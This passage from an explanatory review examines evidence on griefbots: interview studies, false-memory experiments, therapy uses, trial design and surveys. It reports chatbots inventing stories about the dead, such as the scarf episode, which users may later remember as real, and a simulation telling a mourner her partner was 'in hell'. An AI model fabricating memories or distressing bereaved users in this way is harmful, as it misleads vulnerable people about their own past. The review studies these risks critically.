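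When a participant became distressed during an interview, Li and Lan paused and switched to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. As a result, the most distressed participants probably gave the least detailed accounts.

These interviews also cannot establish that a griefbot caused anything. Grief usually eases over a year, so someone who has used a griefbot for a year will often feel better than at the start, and may credit the griefbot. Neither team compared users with similar mourners who had no griefbot. Scientific American reports that the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor worries most about the risk to people in the first shock of a death. The grief therapist Robert Neimeyer, who worked on the 2023 study, worries most about the 7 to 10% of bereaved people who are persistently anxious in their relationships. Neither study measured that kind of anxiety, and Li and Lan did not publish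 how long ago each death had happened.

A single good interview with an articulate user is enough to show that it is possible for a person to know exactly what a griefbot is and still lose track of which memories are her own.

### The photograph and the scarf

A 29-year-old user whom Li and Lan call S17 had spent six months with a griefbot of her grandmother, which she had made on Doubao with a voice copied from recordings. In response to an old photograph, the griefbot told a story about S17 supposedly refusing to wear a scarf and winding it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 described the griefbot as a crutch that could support her for a moment.

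Many current chatbots can interpret pictures, so a scarf or windblown hair in the photograph may have suggested the story. But a photograph can't show what happened between two people a minute earlier. Unless S17 had described the episode to the chatbot herself, the model made up the refusal and the gesture, and any resemblance to real events was luck.

S17 could have reasoned this way and dismissed the reply, but her doubt is understandable. Everyone forgets most of their childhood, so not remembering a windy day is poor evidence that it never happened. The story was also bound to suit her grandmother, because the model was following S17's own description of her. S17 could ask her mother, but relatives may well not remember something so small.

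When Li and Lan spoke to her, S17 was unsure but had not formed a false belief. The greater danger comes later, because people often remember a story after forgetting where they heard it. In five years she might remember the scarf but not that it came from the chatbot. Nobody has checked whether this happens to griefbot users. A researcher could ask people to write down their memories of the dead person before they start using a griefbot, and a year later compare what they remember with the memories of mourners who used only photographs.

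*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a user of Character.AI, a role-play chatbot service, who warned a bereaved person that a bot could overwrite real memories.

### How invented details become memories

Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, analyses memory distortion in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. SmarterArticles (2026) explains and quotes her argument in *The Dead Did Not Say That*. Her definition of memory distortion covers only misrepresentations of the dead person, so an accurate guess that enters the user's memory would not count.

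Ward traces the problem to what she calls "boundary conflation". A griefbot may repeat something the person wrote, extend one of their known opinions to a new subject, or make something up. All three appear under the same name and in the same style, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them.

She compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of it agrees with what you already know, so you trust the rest, and your idea of the author changes a little. If someone had invented some of the new passages, the accurate ones would have made you more likely to believe the invented ones. The familiar tone of voice had the same effect on S17.

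Ward says three things make matters worse. People overestimate how accurate language models are, and they tend to think a source is more capable if it responds to them. Grief can also impair thinking, so a mourner may find it hard to check anything.

Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness, not information. Ward replies that they will get information anyway. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with an idea of what he would have thought, even if that wasn't why they asked.

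Experiments on other kinds of chatbot support parts of this account. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime, and most then answered questions about it, some of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were asked no questions, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey.

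*Slip Through the Chat* describes a closer test of Ward's claim about sources that respond. Researchers gave 180 people an article, then had some read a misleading summary of it and others discuss it with a misleading chatbot. The summary produced false memories, but the chatbot produced significantly more. Conversation therefore seems to add to the effect of the false information itself.

In both experiments, the researchers planted the errors on purpose, and participants were recalling something they had seen or read very recently. A granddaughter has years of knowledge against which to check a false detail about her grandmother, but she may remember any one childhood afternoon much less clearly than a video she saw the same day. The experiments make Ward's mechanism credible but don't show how strong it is in grief.

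### Memory without chatbots

People's memories of the dead also change without a griefbot, because people rebuild the past each time they recall it and their present feelings influence the result. In *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, Tharin Pillay gives the example of a man who used to yell at his wife but whose family described him after his death as the most wonderful man in the world. One of the Character.AI users likewise compared using a griefbot to talking at a grave and imagining the answer.

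Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive, and that imagining a parent's reaction or hearing a sibling's version of events can change what someone remembers. She argues that a griefbot changes memories in a riskier way, because the user did not create the new material and cannot easily check it.

The reply answers some of Li and Lan's findings well. The woman who was letting go of her father's sternness was doing what bereaved people commonly do, and she might have done the same with a photograph album. The reply is less convincing about the scarf. A brother who misremembers a family holiday was at least there, unlike the model, and his sister can argue with him. If S17 had argued with the model, it might well have agreed with her and produced another version.

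A griefbot can also generate new stories every night for years, many more than the few a brother tells at Christmas. Even if each were no more misleading than one of his, together they could mislead far more.

A changed picture of the dead is not always a bad result. The Scientific American writer asked his simulated father why he had always been so selfish. The model answered that he had been used to fighting for what he wanted, and then wrote, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The writer thought this was a fair point, and came away with more empathy for his father and less attachment to his own bitter account of him. His father never said the line, so if it misrepresents him, it could be distortion by Ward's definition. It could equally be an insight that a friend or a novel might have prompted. The writer is protected because he knows the model wrote the line.

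### Whom distortion might wrong

A user who wants to remember her grandmother but ends up partly remembering a chatbot has not got what she wanted. Ward treats this as an epistemic harm, or damage to what a person knows. It can occur even if the user feels better, so her satisfaction is not evidence that she was unharmed. S17 was also harmed in a second way, because the output of a system with no information about the day made her doubt her own memory.

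It is harder to say that the woman who idealised her father was wronged, because she knew she was idealising him and preferred to. Anyone who thinks she was wronged would have to argue that people should remember their parents accurately whether or not they want to.

The father might also have a complaint, though philosophers dispute whether the dead can be wronged. His daughter's affection is moving towards a gentler man who did not exist, and he can no longer object. The complaint is clearer when a model gives someone opinions they would have rejected, for example on politics or religion, and the family comes to believe the person held them.

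Children who never knew the person have no memories of them for a chatbot to distort. The engineer's daughter knows her grandfather only through the simulation, her father and whatever else the family has kept. Her father can correct mistakes while he sits beside her and explains, but if she uses the model alone after he dies, there may be nobody left to correct them.

Ward thinks the harm depends on a griefbot's design. A griefbot could, for instance, mark the sentences it takes word for word from a letter and show the letter's date. This would restore the distinction between quoted and invented text, which she says current systems blur. But each mark would also remind users that the rest is invented, which many of Li and Lan's participants were working hard to forget.

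### Three individual cases

Joshua Barbeau's exchanges with a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, are probably the best-known griefbot conversations. Magazines still retell the story, as in *His Girlfriend Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied* (Simon-Lawrence, 2026). Pereira died of a rare liver disease in 2012. In 2020 Barbeau, a Canadian writer, gave Project December a short description of her and some of her old messages, then talked with the resulting chatbot through the night. The *San Francisco Chronicle* published long extracts in 2021, so readers can see what the software wrote without relying on his memory.

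Barbeau found comfort in the exchange. His case shows that a griefbot conversation can be intense and welcome many years after a death. But he was not newly bereaved, and Project December sold conversation in limited amounts, so each simulation would eventually run out, whereas a free chatbot on a phone has no such limit.

The television documentary that Lindemann cites is *Meeting You*, which the South Korean broadcaster MBC showed in 2020. It features Jang Ji-sung, whose daughter Nayeon died in 2016, aged seven. A production team spent months building a virtual version of Nayeon. Wearing a headset and special gloves, Jang met her in a park. They celebrated Nayeon's birthday, and at the end the virtual Nayeon lay down to sleep and a butterfly flew away. Jang wept throughout, and afterwards described the meeting as a happy time and a dream she had always wanted.

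Some viewers accused the programme of exploiting her. The experience was scripted, with no unplanned remarks, and included a farewell. If it helped her, the planned ending may have been why.

Christi Angel, who appears in the 2024 documentary *Eternal You*, set up a simulation of her dead partner on Project December. In an unscripted conversation, the simulated partner told her that he was "in hell". Angel knew she was talking to software, but as a practising Christian she thought the statement could be true, and she had no way to check it. Her distress came from a few words in one conversation, not from overuse or from mistaking software for a person. Makers have since trained chatbots to avoid cruel replies, so her experience may be rarer now, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

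A chatbot can also disappoint a grieving user by malfunctioning. One man whom Xygkou and colleagues interviewed had been using Replika as a friend when his stepfather died. At first it asked how he was, said it was sorry and sometimes led him through a meditation. After a while, he wanted to talk about his feelings but had to deal with a technical fault instead. The replies stopped making sense and seemed angry with him for no reason he could find, though he told the researchers that none were hurtful.

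## Supervised sessions, therapy and the missing trials

Interviews with established users miss people who quit after a bad first conversation. Researchers can include some of these people by supplying the griefbot and watching the first conversation. Manning and colleagues did this at the University of Colorado Boulder with the 16 bereaved people whose short descriptions they gave to ChatGPT. Other authors think therapists might use griefbots in treatment. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of a griefbot, with or without a therapist.

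### Sixteen first conversations

The participants were aged 22 to 50 and were recruited through social media and personal referrals. Ten had lost a grandparent, and none had lost a spouse or a child. Only two of the deaths had happened within the past year, and three at least 20 years earlier. Everyone had to be willing to talk to an AI version of the person they had lost, so the sample left out people who disliked the idea.

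Each participant had two typed chats of about 20 minutes over Zoom. The model spoke as the dead person in one chat, and in the other it introduced itself as something like a family archivist and talked about the dead person. The team randomised the order so that familiarity with the first chat would not always favour the same version, then interviewed each participant about both.

The sessions had safeguards that a mourner using an app alone does not have. A facilitator asked participants whether they felt ready, stayed on camera throughout and had details of counselling services to offer. An operator read every reply before sending it, which took 60 to 90 seconds a message and limited a 20-minute chat to at most 20 replies. In CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost, what would you want*, Jack Manning, who lost his sister when they were children, says he had expected participants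 to find the chats creepy and was "completely wrong". He still found it "a very scary thought" that his 11-year-old self might have had such a conversation alone late at night.

Most participants felt closer to the dead person when the model spoke as that person. One man said it was like actually talking with his grandfather. A woman whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death thanked the model for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. Another woman said she was getting closure she had badly needed. (The paper variously describes the person she had lost as her grandmother, her mother and her sister.) She said this within an hour or so of the chat, and the study ended there, so nobody knows whether the feeling lasted.

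According to CU Boulder, participants preferred the first-person version "across the board", but the paper includes exceptions. One woman found the first-person version "almost too real" and preferred the third-person one because it felt less like impersonation. Another thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at her rather than with her. She did not miss her grandmother, and the likeness brought her no comfort.

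People judged both versions mainly by whether the words sounded right. One man stopped finding his simulated stepfather convincing when it used a greeting his real stepfather would never have used, although the model had the stepfather's background right. A woman recognised "mija", a Spanish endearment her grandmother would have used, but not the other Spanish phrases the model added. Someone else complained that the replies were long and dry, like emails rather than texts. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the bot had got it, though almost any affectionate relative could have asked it.

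Manning and colleagues conclude that emotional fit mattered more than factual accuracy, but their set-up made this result likely. A model working from a paragraph had few facts to get right, and participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known. In those cases they could judge an answer's tone but couldn't tell whether it was true, so false answers could distort their memories.

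The third-person version was a weak safeguard. Several participants began calling the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One man asked, "What would you tell me if you were here?" The model replied in the third person, and he accepted the answer as sounding like his grandfather. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. Another participant did not see the chatbot as a person but said "you" to it anyway, which fits the idea that users are playing a game of make-believe. The third-person version also made some people uncomfortable. The man who had asked for advice disliked hearing a stranger claim to represent his grandfather.

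Many participants feared dependence, though usually for other people. One woman found her own conversation deeply meaningful but worried about her brother, who was still asking months after the death, "How could she do this to me?" She thought he could become addicted to looking for an answer and that none would ever be enough. The attachment account predicts something similar for people with intense yearning. All 16 participants said they would use the technology again, according to CU Boulder. But people may underestimate their own risk, and two short chats could not show whether these participants did.

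The operator also used an old model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. A current model can reply within seconds, speak aloud and keep its messages short when told to, so a commercial griefbot could now avoid many of the faults participants noticed, and might feel closer as a result.

### From the empty chair to an avatar

Grief therapists already ask some patients to talk to the dead. In the "empty chair" exercise, the patient speaks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, then answers from that person's point of view. Hatherley and colleagues recount a session that Robert Neimeyer held with Maria, who was 45 and grieving a terminated pregnancy. She told her daughter, "I still loved you." Neimeyer suggested the present tense, "I do love you." She repeated it, hesitated, and added that it should have been enough but she had had her own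 needs. He encouraged her to tell her daughter what those needs were.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest that an avatar could play the dead person in therapy. The patient might begin by writing a letter, then move on to the empty chair, and then talk to the avatar, with the dead person seeming more present at each step. Therapists use the same gradual exposure to treat fears. The patient would then use the avatar less and less, in what Hatherley and colleagues call a "soft goodbye". Building the avatar could also be therapeutic, much as art therapists ask people to paint the dead or fill a memory box. The patient would have to decide which turns of phrase and which contradictions to keep. Current griefbot services leave little room for such choices because they typically offer a menu of preset traits.

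But an avatar would take over half of the exercise. In the usual version, the patient speaks for both sides, so the answers reveal what the patient hopes or fears the dead person thought, and the therapist can work with that. Maria's remark about her own needs came after a pause that a chatbot might have filled. Hatherley and colleagues accept that a language model's replies do not express the patient's memories or assumptions, and leave the question of whether this helps or hinders to future research. A therapist could perhaps keep the benefit by asking the patient to answer for the dead person first, then showing the model's reply and discussing which sounds more like the person.

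They cite studies in which the empty chair reduced symptoms of complicated grief, an older name for roughly what is now called prolonged grief disorder. One of these was an open trial with no comparison group, and another tested a group therapy program in which the empty chair was only one part. Even if the exercise works, nobody has shown that adding an avatar improves it.

A therapist can also play the dead person using a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated video. Hoek, Metselaar and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*. Software first learns the dead person's face from photographs or video. The therapist then sits in another room and speaks to a camera, and the software turns the therapist's face into the dead person's in real time. In the version they describe, the voice remains the therapist's own. According to Psychotherapy Networker's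 *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?*, the therapist sometimes prepares a script, and the patient can ask to return to an ordinary video call at any time.

This arrangement removes the risk that a model will generate something cruel, as when a chatbot told Christi Angel that her partner was "in hell". But patients may confuse the therapist with the person they have lost, or become attached to the image. In a 2020 Dutch documentary, a woman about to talk with a deepfake of her late husband said it felt like "going on a date with him". She worried that she would want to do it more often.

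Hatherley and colleagues argue that an AI avatar is better than a deepfake in two ways: the patient helps to make it, and a model trained on messages from the person it represents can reproduce their phrasing and draw on details of their life. The phrasing may well be accurate, but the model could still invent details of the person's life.

Therapy might require an inaccurate model. Hoek and colleagues describe a case report in which a therapist used a deepfake to play the attackers of two women with post-traumatic stress disorder after sexual violence. The therapist answered with empathy, which the real men would not have shown, to reduce the women's self-blame. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that an avatar of an abusive parent could leave out the hostile language to help a patient forgive. They compare this to an actor taking liberties with a historical figure. The comparison works if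 the patient knows what has changed. Otherwise, a son might forgive his father because of an apology his father never made.

None of these authors recommends routine use yet. Hoek and colleagues would offer deepfake therapy only within clinical research until there is evidence that it works and that no less intrusive treatment would do. *Artificial Continuing Bonds* (Manevich and Aluma, 2025) proposes a framework with four parts: ethical and regulatory oversight, better theory, empirical research and clinically informed practice.

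### Choosing patients and knowing when to stop

Therapists already avoid imagined dialogues with certain patients, and Hatherley and colleagues would apply the same exclusions to avatars. They list severe traumatic stress, delusional symptoms, and religious convictions that rule out purely symbolic contact with the dead. A careful therapist might have turned Angel away because her faith allowed her to believe what the chatbot wrote. Hoek and colleagues also want therapists to consider whether a patient is prone to addiction.

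A grief therapy study listed on the website Syfrah has more specific criteria. It accepts adults diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder whose loved one died at least a year ago. Grief must be their main problem, and they must score at least 30 on the Inventory of Complicated Grief, a standard questionnaire. The study excludes people with active suicidal thoughts, a current or past psychotic disorder, or an active substance use disorder. Similar rules would suit a first study of avatars, although they would select the people who may be most at risk from constant access to an avatar.

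The amount of access therefore matters, and "supervised" can mean very different things. Hatherley and colleagues imagine Eric, a man in his twenties whose mother has died of cancer. His therapist recommends that he build an avatar of her, talk to it over the coming week and keep a journal to discuss at the next session. Eric would be alone with the avatar for days, whereas in Boulder an operator read every message before it arrived. A more cautious therapist could use the avatar only in the consulting room and agree with Eric on a purpose, such as making an overdue apology.

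In another version of the story, Eric makes the avatar himself and ends up spending several hours a day with it, and his therapist has to help him separate from it. Manevich and Haber propose suspending a former-self model if it appears to be displacing a relationship or making grief worse, and the same rule would make sense for an avatar like Eric's. Warning signs could include use outside the agreed times, cancelled plans with friends, decisions based on the avatar's advice, or grief scores that worsen at two appointments in a row. Use should stop at once if the person has suicidal thoughts, but a single tearful session is not reason enough to stop, because imagined dialogues are often painful even when they help.

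### What researchers have tested

After the South Korean documentary *Meeting You*, Pizzoli, Monzani and colleagues discussed possible side effects of virtual reality for mourners, along with therapeutic uses that were still hypothetical, in *From virtual to real healing* (2021). The evidence has not advanced much since. In 2025, *Mental Health Professionals’ Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* described the psychological impact of griefbots as still untested. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the evidence could not yet show whether avatars help bereaved patients, harm them or make no difference. A project at Aarhus University in Denmark will add evidence, but mainly from interviews and ethnography, according to the university's *Conversations with the dead*.

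The closest thing to a treatment trial is a planned study of nine people with prolonged grief. Behaviorist Book Club's *Virtual rescripting after loss using deepfake technology in prolonged grief treatment* summarises the protocol, which Petkovski and colleagues published in 2026. Patients will use deepfake video to "rescript" painful memories, which means imagining them with a different course or ending. The study has a multiple-baseline design, in which researchers measure each person's symptoms repeatedly and start treatment after waiting periods of different lengths. If people improve only once their own treatment begins, the passage of time is unlikely to explain the improvement. Nine people are enough to learn whether the treatment deserves a bigger trial, but too few to reveal uncommon harms.

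Researchers have tested other kinds of digital grief support more thoroughly than griefbots. Soh, Goh and Koh (2026) reviewed 30 articles and found benefits that included reductions in grief and depression, but the articles covered online support groups, memorial pages and internet therapy as well as chatbots and simulations of the dead. Improvement among people taking an online therapy course is no reason to expect the same from griefbots.

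The randomised trials in this area, which assign treatments by chance, also test tools other than AI models of the dead. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) assigned 177 people aged 60 or over with prolonged grief symptoms to a web-based self-help course or an active control. Researchers in Wales are running a feasibility trial of Spring PGD, a guided digital therapy (ISRCTN, *Feasibility randomised controlled trial of Spring PGD, a digital guided therapy*, 2025). Universitat Jaume I in Spain plans to enrol 141 adults to compare two online versions of its treatment with a waiting list, according to its *Technology-supported treatments for prolonged grief (PGD)*.

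One planned trial uses AI, but as a writing aid. Peking University's *AI-GF-GNW on Prolonged Grief Reactions* lists three groups: guided writing about grief with AI assistance, guided writing without feedback, and free writing. The trial is for bereaved adolescents and had not begun recruiting in May 2026. Its design would also suit griefbots, because comparing the two guided groups should show what the AI adds to the writing.

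### How many people a trial would need

If 16 people chosen at random used a griefbot and none came to harm, that would be only weak evidence of safety. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that all 16 escape it is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.17. At the usual 95% confidence level, the griefbot could therefore still harm as many as 17% of users. If it harmed one user in 20, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 16 were harmed. Researchers would need about 300 people, none of them harmed, to put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 1%.

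The Boulder participants were not a random sample, and Manning and colleagues did not measure grief symptoms over time. Even the 17% bound therefore cannot be applied to griefbot users in general.

To find out whether griefbots change the severity of grief, researchers would compare average questionnaire scores in two groups. They usually express the gap as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A difference of 0.3 is modest. It would mean that the average griefbot user was doing better, or worse, than about 62% of the comparison group. Trials conventionally aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is then:

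2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the trial would have to start with about 220 in each group. Welzel and colleagues needed almost two years to recruit and assess 177 people, so a trial of this size would be a large project but not an unrealistic one. If the Spanish trial divides its 141 people equally among three groups, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more between any two of them.

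A trial of whether griefbots cause prolonged grief disorder would have to be much larger. Lu and colleagues put the usual rate after a natural death at about 10%. If griefbots raised it to 15%, that would mean one extra case for every 20 users, a serious harm for a consumer product. Using the same conventions, the number in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

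Researchers could make the trial smaller by recruiting people at higher risk. If griefbots also multiplied the 49% rate after unnatural deaths by one and a half, a trial could detect the increase with about 60 people per group. But an ethics committee would have good reason to object to giving a possibly harmful product to the people most likely to be harmed.

### A trial worth running

The trial should recruit people who already want a griefbot and assign them to groups at random, so that the groups are alike at the start.

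A waiting list would be a poor comparison on its own, because people with a griefbot also write about the person, look through old messages and get attention from a research team, any of which might help. A second group could do the same preparation and have equally long conversations with a chatbot that asks about the dead person but does not imitate anyone. The Boulder sessions suggest that participants may start calling the comparison chatbot "grandma", so researchers would have to check the transcripts for that. A third group could receive the usual support, which would show whether either chatbot is better than none.

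People in the comparison groups could make a griefbot at home with a free chatbot. If a fifth of them did so and it had the same effect, a true difference of 0.3 would shrink to 0.24, and each group would need about 270 people. Researchers should ask all participants about outside use but still analyse them in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

Measurements should begin before anyone uses the griefbot and continue for at least a year, including several months after access ends. Relief right after a chat is a poor guide to the long-term effect. Interviewers should assess grief without knowing which group each participant is in, and researchers should use software logs to track whether use rises or falls. Newly bereaved participants need the longest follow-up, because doctors cannot diagnose prolonged grief disorder in the first months after a death. The same trial could test for memory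 distortion if participants wrote down their memories at the start.

Trials could sensibly begin with a few supervised sessions for people bereaved more than a year ago, and test home use only if those go well. Even a trial with 175 people per group that found no difference could not rule out a true effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

An independent board should be able to halt the trial under rules it has set in advance. In the larger trial, for example, the board could review the results when half the participants had finished, about 340 in each group. If griefbots raised the rate of prolonged grief disorder from 10% to 15%, there would be about 34 cases in the comparison group and 51 among griefbot users. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, which is enough reason to stop giving people the griefbot. The board should require much stronger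 evidence to end the trial early because griefbots seem to help, since the benefit might disappear once people lose access.

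## Surveys of mourners, families, clinicians and the public

No one has run such a trial yet, so the largest samples come from surveys. These can reach people whom interviews with users miss, including those who would never try a griefbot. But most people have never talked to one, so their answers usually describe a product they are imagining.

### A wish that predicts worse grief

In *I want my loved one back virtually*, Kawashima, Kempe and Koga asked bereaved people in Japan how much they wanted to keep a digital bond with the person they had lost. Those with a stronger desire had more severe symptoms of prolonged grief disorder about five months later. Manevich and Haber cite this as some evidence for the concern that griefbots could stop people adapting to a death. The link was statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was large.

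Kawashima and colleagues measured desire for a griefbot, which someone can have without ever using one. A widow who longs to hear her husband's voice, has no griefbot and is still in great pain five months later fits the finding.

Severe grief could also produce the wish to hear a simulated voice. *The Sound of Grief* (Pizzoli, Vergani and colleagues, 2024) lists, among the possible signs of disordered grief, a desire for sights, sounds, smells or textures that make the dead person feel nearer. Wanting to hear a simulated voice is close to one of those signs. If it is one, the Japanese study partly used a symptom of prolonged grief to predict prolonged grief. *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased* (2025), a laboratory study of 72 bereaved adults, also linked stronger symptoms to a pull towards the dead. Its task tested what people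 attended to when they could look freely.

The usual remedy is to adjust for symptoms at the start of the study, which in effect compares people who began with the same symptom scores. If those who want a digital bond still do worse, their higher starting scores don't fully explain the gap. More severe grief at the start could still explain part of it, because questionnaires measure grief imperfectly and adjusting for their scores doesn't remove all of the original difference.

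Suppose that wanting a digital bond has no effect on grief at all. The severity of a person's grief drives both the wish (a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match) and symptoms five months later (a correlation of 0.8). The wish and the later symptoms will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adjusting for a perfect measure of grief would reduce this to zero. If a fifth of the variation in questionnaire scores is noise, however, the wish will still seem to have a standardised effect of:

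(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5²) = 0.1

A study of 500 people would find this false effect statistically significant about four times in five.

Adjustment also treats two people with the same score as alike. One may have lost her husband eight months ago and be improving steadily, while the other lost hers three years ago and has not changed. The second woman is more likely to have the same score in five months, and she may also be the one who wants a griefbot. Loneliness could also increase both the desire for a griefbot and later symptoms, but researchers can adjust for it only if they measured it.

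Measuring use would help, but it would not show whether the use or the stronger grief came first. *Grief-related social media use and perceived social media support among bereaved students* reports that students who used social media more for their grief had stronger grief reactions, even after adjustment for continuing bonds and mental distress. Using social media might make grief worse, or students in more pain might turn to it more.

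### What makes people willing

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, found a similar link between grief and willingness. They analysed 129 survey responses in a study of relatives of people who had died of cancer. The survey covered AI replicas and virtual memorials, and included the Inventory of Complicated Grief. They based the survey on a standard theory of why people adopt new technology, adding grief and ethics to the usual predictors. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the intention to use the technology.

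| Predictor | What it covers | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concern | Moral judgement of the technology | 0.70 |
| Performance expectancy | Whether it would help | 0.66 |
| Social influence | Whether other people favour it | 0.59 |
| Complicated grief | Severity of grief symptoms | 0.43 |
| Facilitating conditions | Having the means and support to use it | 0.40 |
| Effort expectancy | How easy or hard it would be to use | −0.17 |

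Grief severity alone accounts for about 19% of the variation in intention (0.43 squared), and the belief that the technology would help accounts for about 43%. With a sample of 129 people, the true correlation for grief could plausibly be between 0.28 and 0.56.

The figure for ethical concern is surprising if a high score means that someone is worried, because the most worried people would be the keenest on the technology. But Fu and colleagues also use the phrase "ethical identification", and if a high score means that the technology fits a person's values, the result is roughly what one would expect.

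Grief correlated with reported use at 0.45, about as strongly as with intention to use. Fu and colleagues conclude that grief directly affects use, but they take the direction of the effect from their theory. The same correlation could arise if using the technology made grief worse.

The respondents were also young. Sixty-two per cent were aged 18 to 25 and only seven were over 40, so the sample probably included few widows or widowers. These correlations can show which respondents were keener than others, but not what share of them were keen.

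Interviews are better at drawing out people's reasons. Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 people in Guangdong, China, in October 2024, for 45 to 60 minutes each. All had degrees, 19 were teachers, nurses or doctors, and 23 had lost someone. The interviewers asked whether they would be open to a service that could "resurrect" a loved one on a screen for them to interact with. The word "resurrect" may have put some people off. One teacher replied, "They are gone; what is the point of bringing them back?", but she might have answered differently if asked about a chatbot that writes in her mother's style.

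Many of the others attached conditions. One teacher thought a griefbot should help people accept the loss, and that they should then use it less and finally stop. A nurse wanted it to work like a medical device for specific groups, which is close to Lindemann's proposal, whereas a young doctor thought everyone should have the right to use one. Another nurse wanted the government to offer the service cheaply or free, so that fewer families would fall for scams. These positions are reasonable, but they came from people who had never lived with a griefbot and were guessing which limits would work.

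### How many people want one

In a 2026 poll by Willful, a Canadian company that sells online estate planning, 75% of Canadians surveyed did not want an AI chatbot to capture their partner's memories and personality after death, according to CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age*. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports that 76% in Ontario were against it and only 6% wanted to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. If both Ontario figures come from the same question, the other 18% gave another answer or were undecided.

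A woman might say no because she would never talk to such a chatbot, or because she is tempted but believes that her husband would hate it. CTV News describes the result as showing that most Canadians say they would not turn to griefbots to heal their pain, which fits only the first reason.

Bereaved people made a similar distinction in a larger survey by Empathy, a company that sells bereavement support and uses AI in its products. In May 2026, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 6,002 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who had experienced loss, for Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI*. Fifty-six per cent were comfortable with AI handling paperwork, finances or logistics, and the same percentage were comfortable getting information about grief and coping from AI. But most rejected or felt uncomfortable with avatars and clones of the dead.

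Empathy also reports that 97% of those who had used AI while grieving noticed at least one positive effect. This figure covers any use of AI in grief, such as asking a chatbot how to close a bank account, and includes people who noticed only one small benefit, so it is not evidence that griefbots help.

The surveys found different patterns by age, perhaps because their questions differed. Willful found people aged about 46 to 61 slightly more likely than others to want a griefbot. TechRadar's *AI Ghosts* describes a study of attitudes to "AI clones" in which support fell steadily with age, from about a quarter of people in the two youngest generations to 2% of older adults. The question in that study was whether access to avatars could ease the pain of grieving, which someone could believe without wanting a chatbot of their own husband.

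### Clinicians and bereaved children

Children have less say than adults in whether they meet a simulated parent, so the views of the professionals who treat them matter. *Mental Health Professionals’ Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children*, by Yockel and colleagues, surveyed 294 people who said they worked with children facing a parent's death from cancer or another long illness. The questionnaire described AI as "automated smart systems", gave Siri and Alexa as examples, and explained that AI can also recreate the voices, images and conversations of real people.

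Respondents' support for AI varied widely with the question. Eighty-seven per cent saw a role for it in supporting children's mental health, and 93.2% agreed that interacting with an AI likeness of a dead parent could help a grieving child, but only 49% thought AI was appropriate for supporting a child who had lost a parent to cancer. On when to introduce it, 19.4% chose the parent's diagnosis, 19.0% the period of treatment and 12.6% hospice care, while nobody chose the time after the death.

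This looks like a contradiction, since a child can only use a likeness of a dead parent after the parent has died. It is partly resolved if respondents imagined a model that the parent helps to make and the child already knows. Yockel and colleagues called the tool both a "generative ghost" and a legacy-building tool, and the second name suggests something a family starts early. A girl who has spent months recording stories with her mother is in a different position from one who first uses a simulation of her mother the week after the funeral.

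The drop from 93.2% to 49% is harder to explain. Clinicians can easily agree that something could help, because agreeing doesn't commit them to recommending it. Manevich and Haber cite this survey as evidence that clinicians have significant reservations, but a griefbot company could cite the 93.2% as an endorsement.

The sample may also be unreliable. The researchers advertised on professional email lists and social media for about 48 hours and offered $10 for taking part. They discarded 63 of 357 responses as duplicates or unreliable. The remaining respondents had an average age under 33, and 69% were men, although the largest group was child life specialists, who are mostly women in the United States. Some people may have claimed a job they did not have in order to collect the money.

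One of the nurses in Guangdong was more hopeful about children, telling Lu and colleagues that a griefbot could support the emotional development of a child who only vaguely remembers a parent. Such a child would also be the least able to notice fabricated details in its replies.

### Being simulated oneself

All these questions put the respondent in the survivor's place. People may feel differently about being imitated by a model themselves, because they would have no chance to correct it.

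In an early study of how people wanted to pass on their personal data, participants asked for more control over it but found the idea of AI replicas of the dead "creepy", according to UBC's *Where should our digital data go after we die* (2021). Most people had not yet used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. More recently, TechRadar reported that a substantial share of younger people liked the idea of leaving an avatar behind.

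One of Lu and colleagues' interviewees, a programmer, wanted people to decide while still healthy whether to allow an AI model of themselves, because many lose the ability to make decisions near the end of life. In Empathy's survey, 80% of bereaved respondents thought companies should have to get consent before using a person's voice, likeness or data.

A useful survey would ask the same people whether they would use a griefbot and whether they would agree to be made into one. FIPA's *U of M researchers studying digital legacy planning before death* describes a 32-question survey of Canadian adults, designed by researchers in Winnipeg, that partly addresses these questions. Its topics include the ethics of chatbots modelled on the dead and whether respondents would ever want a model to represent them.

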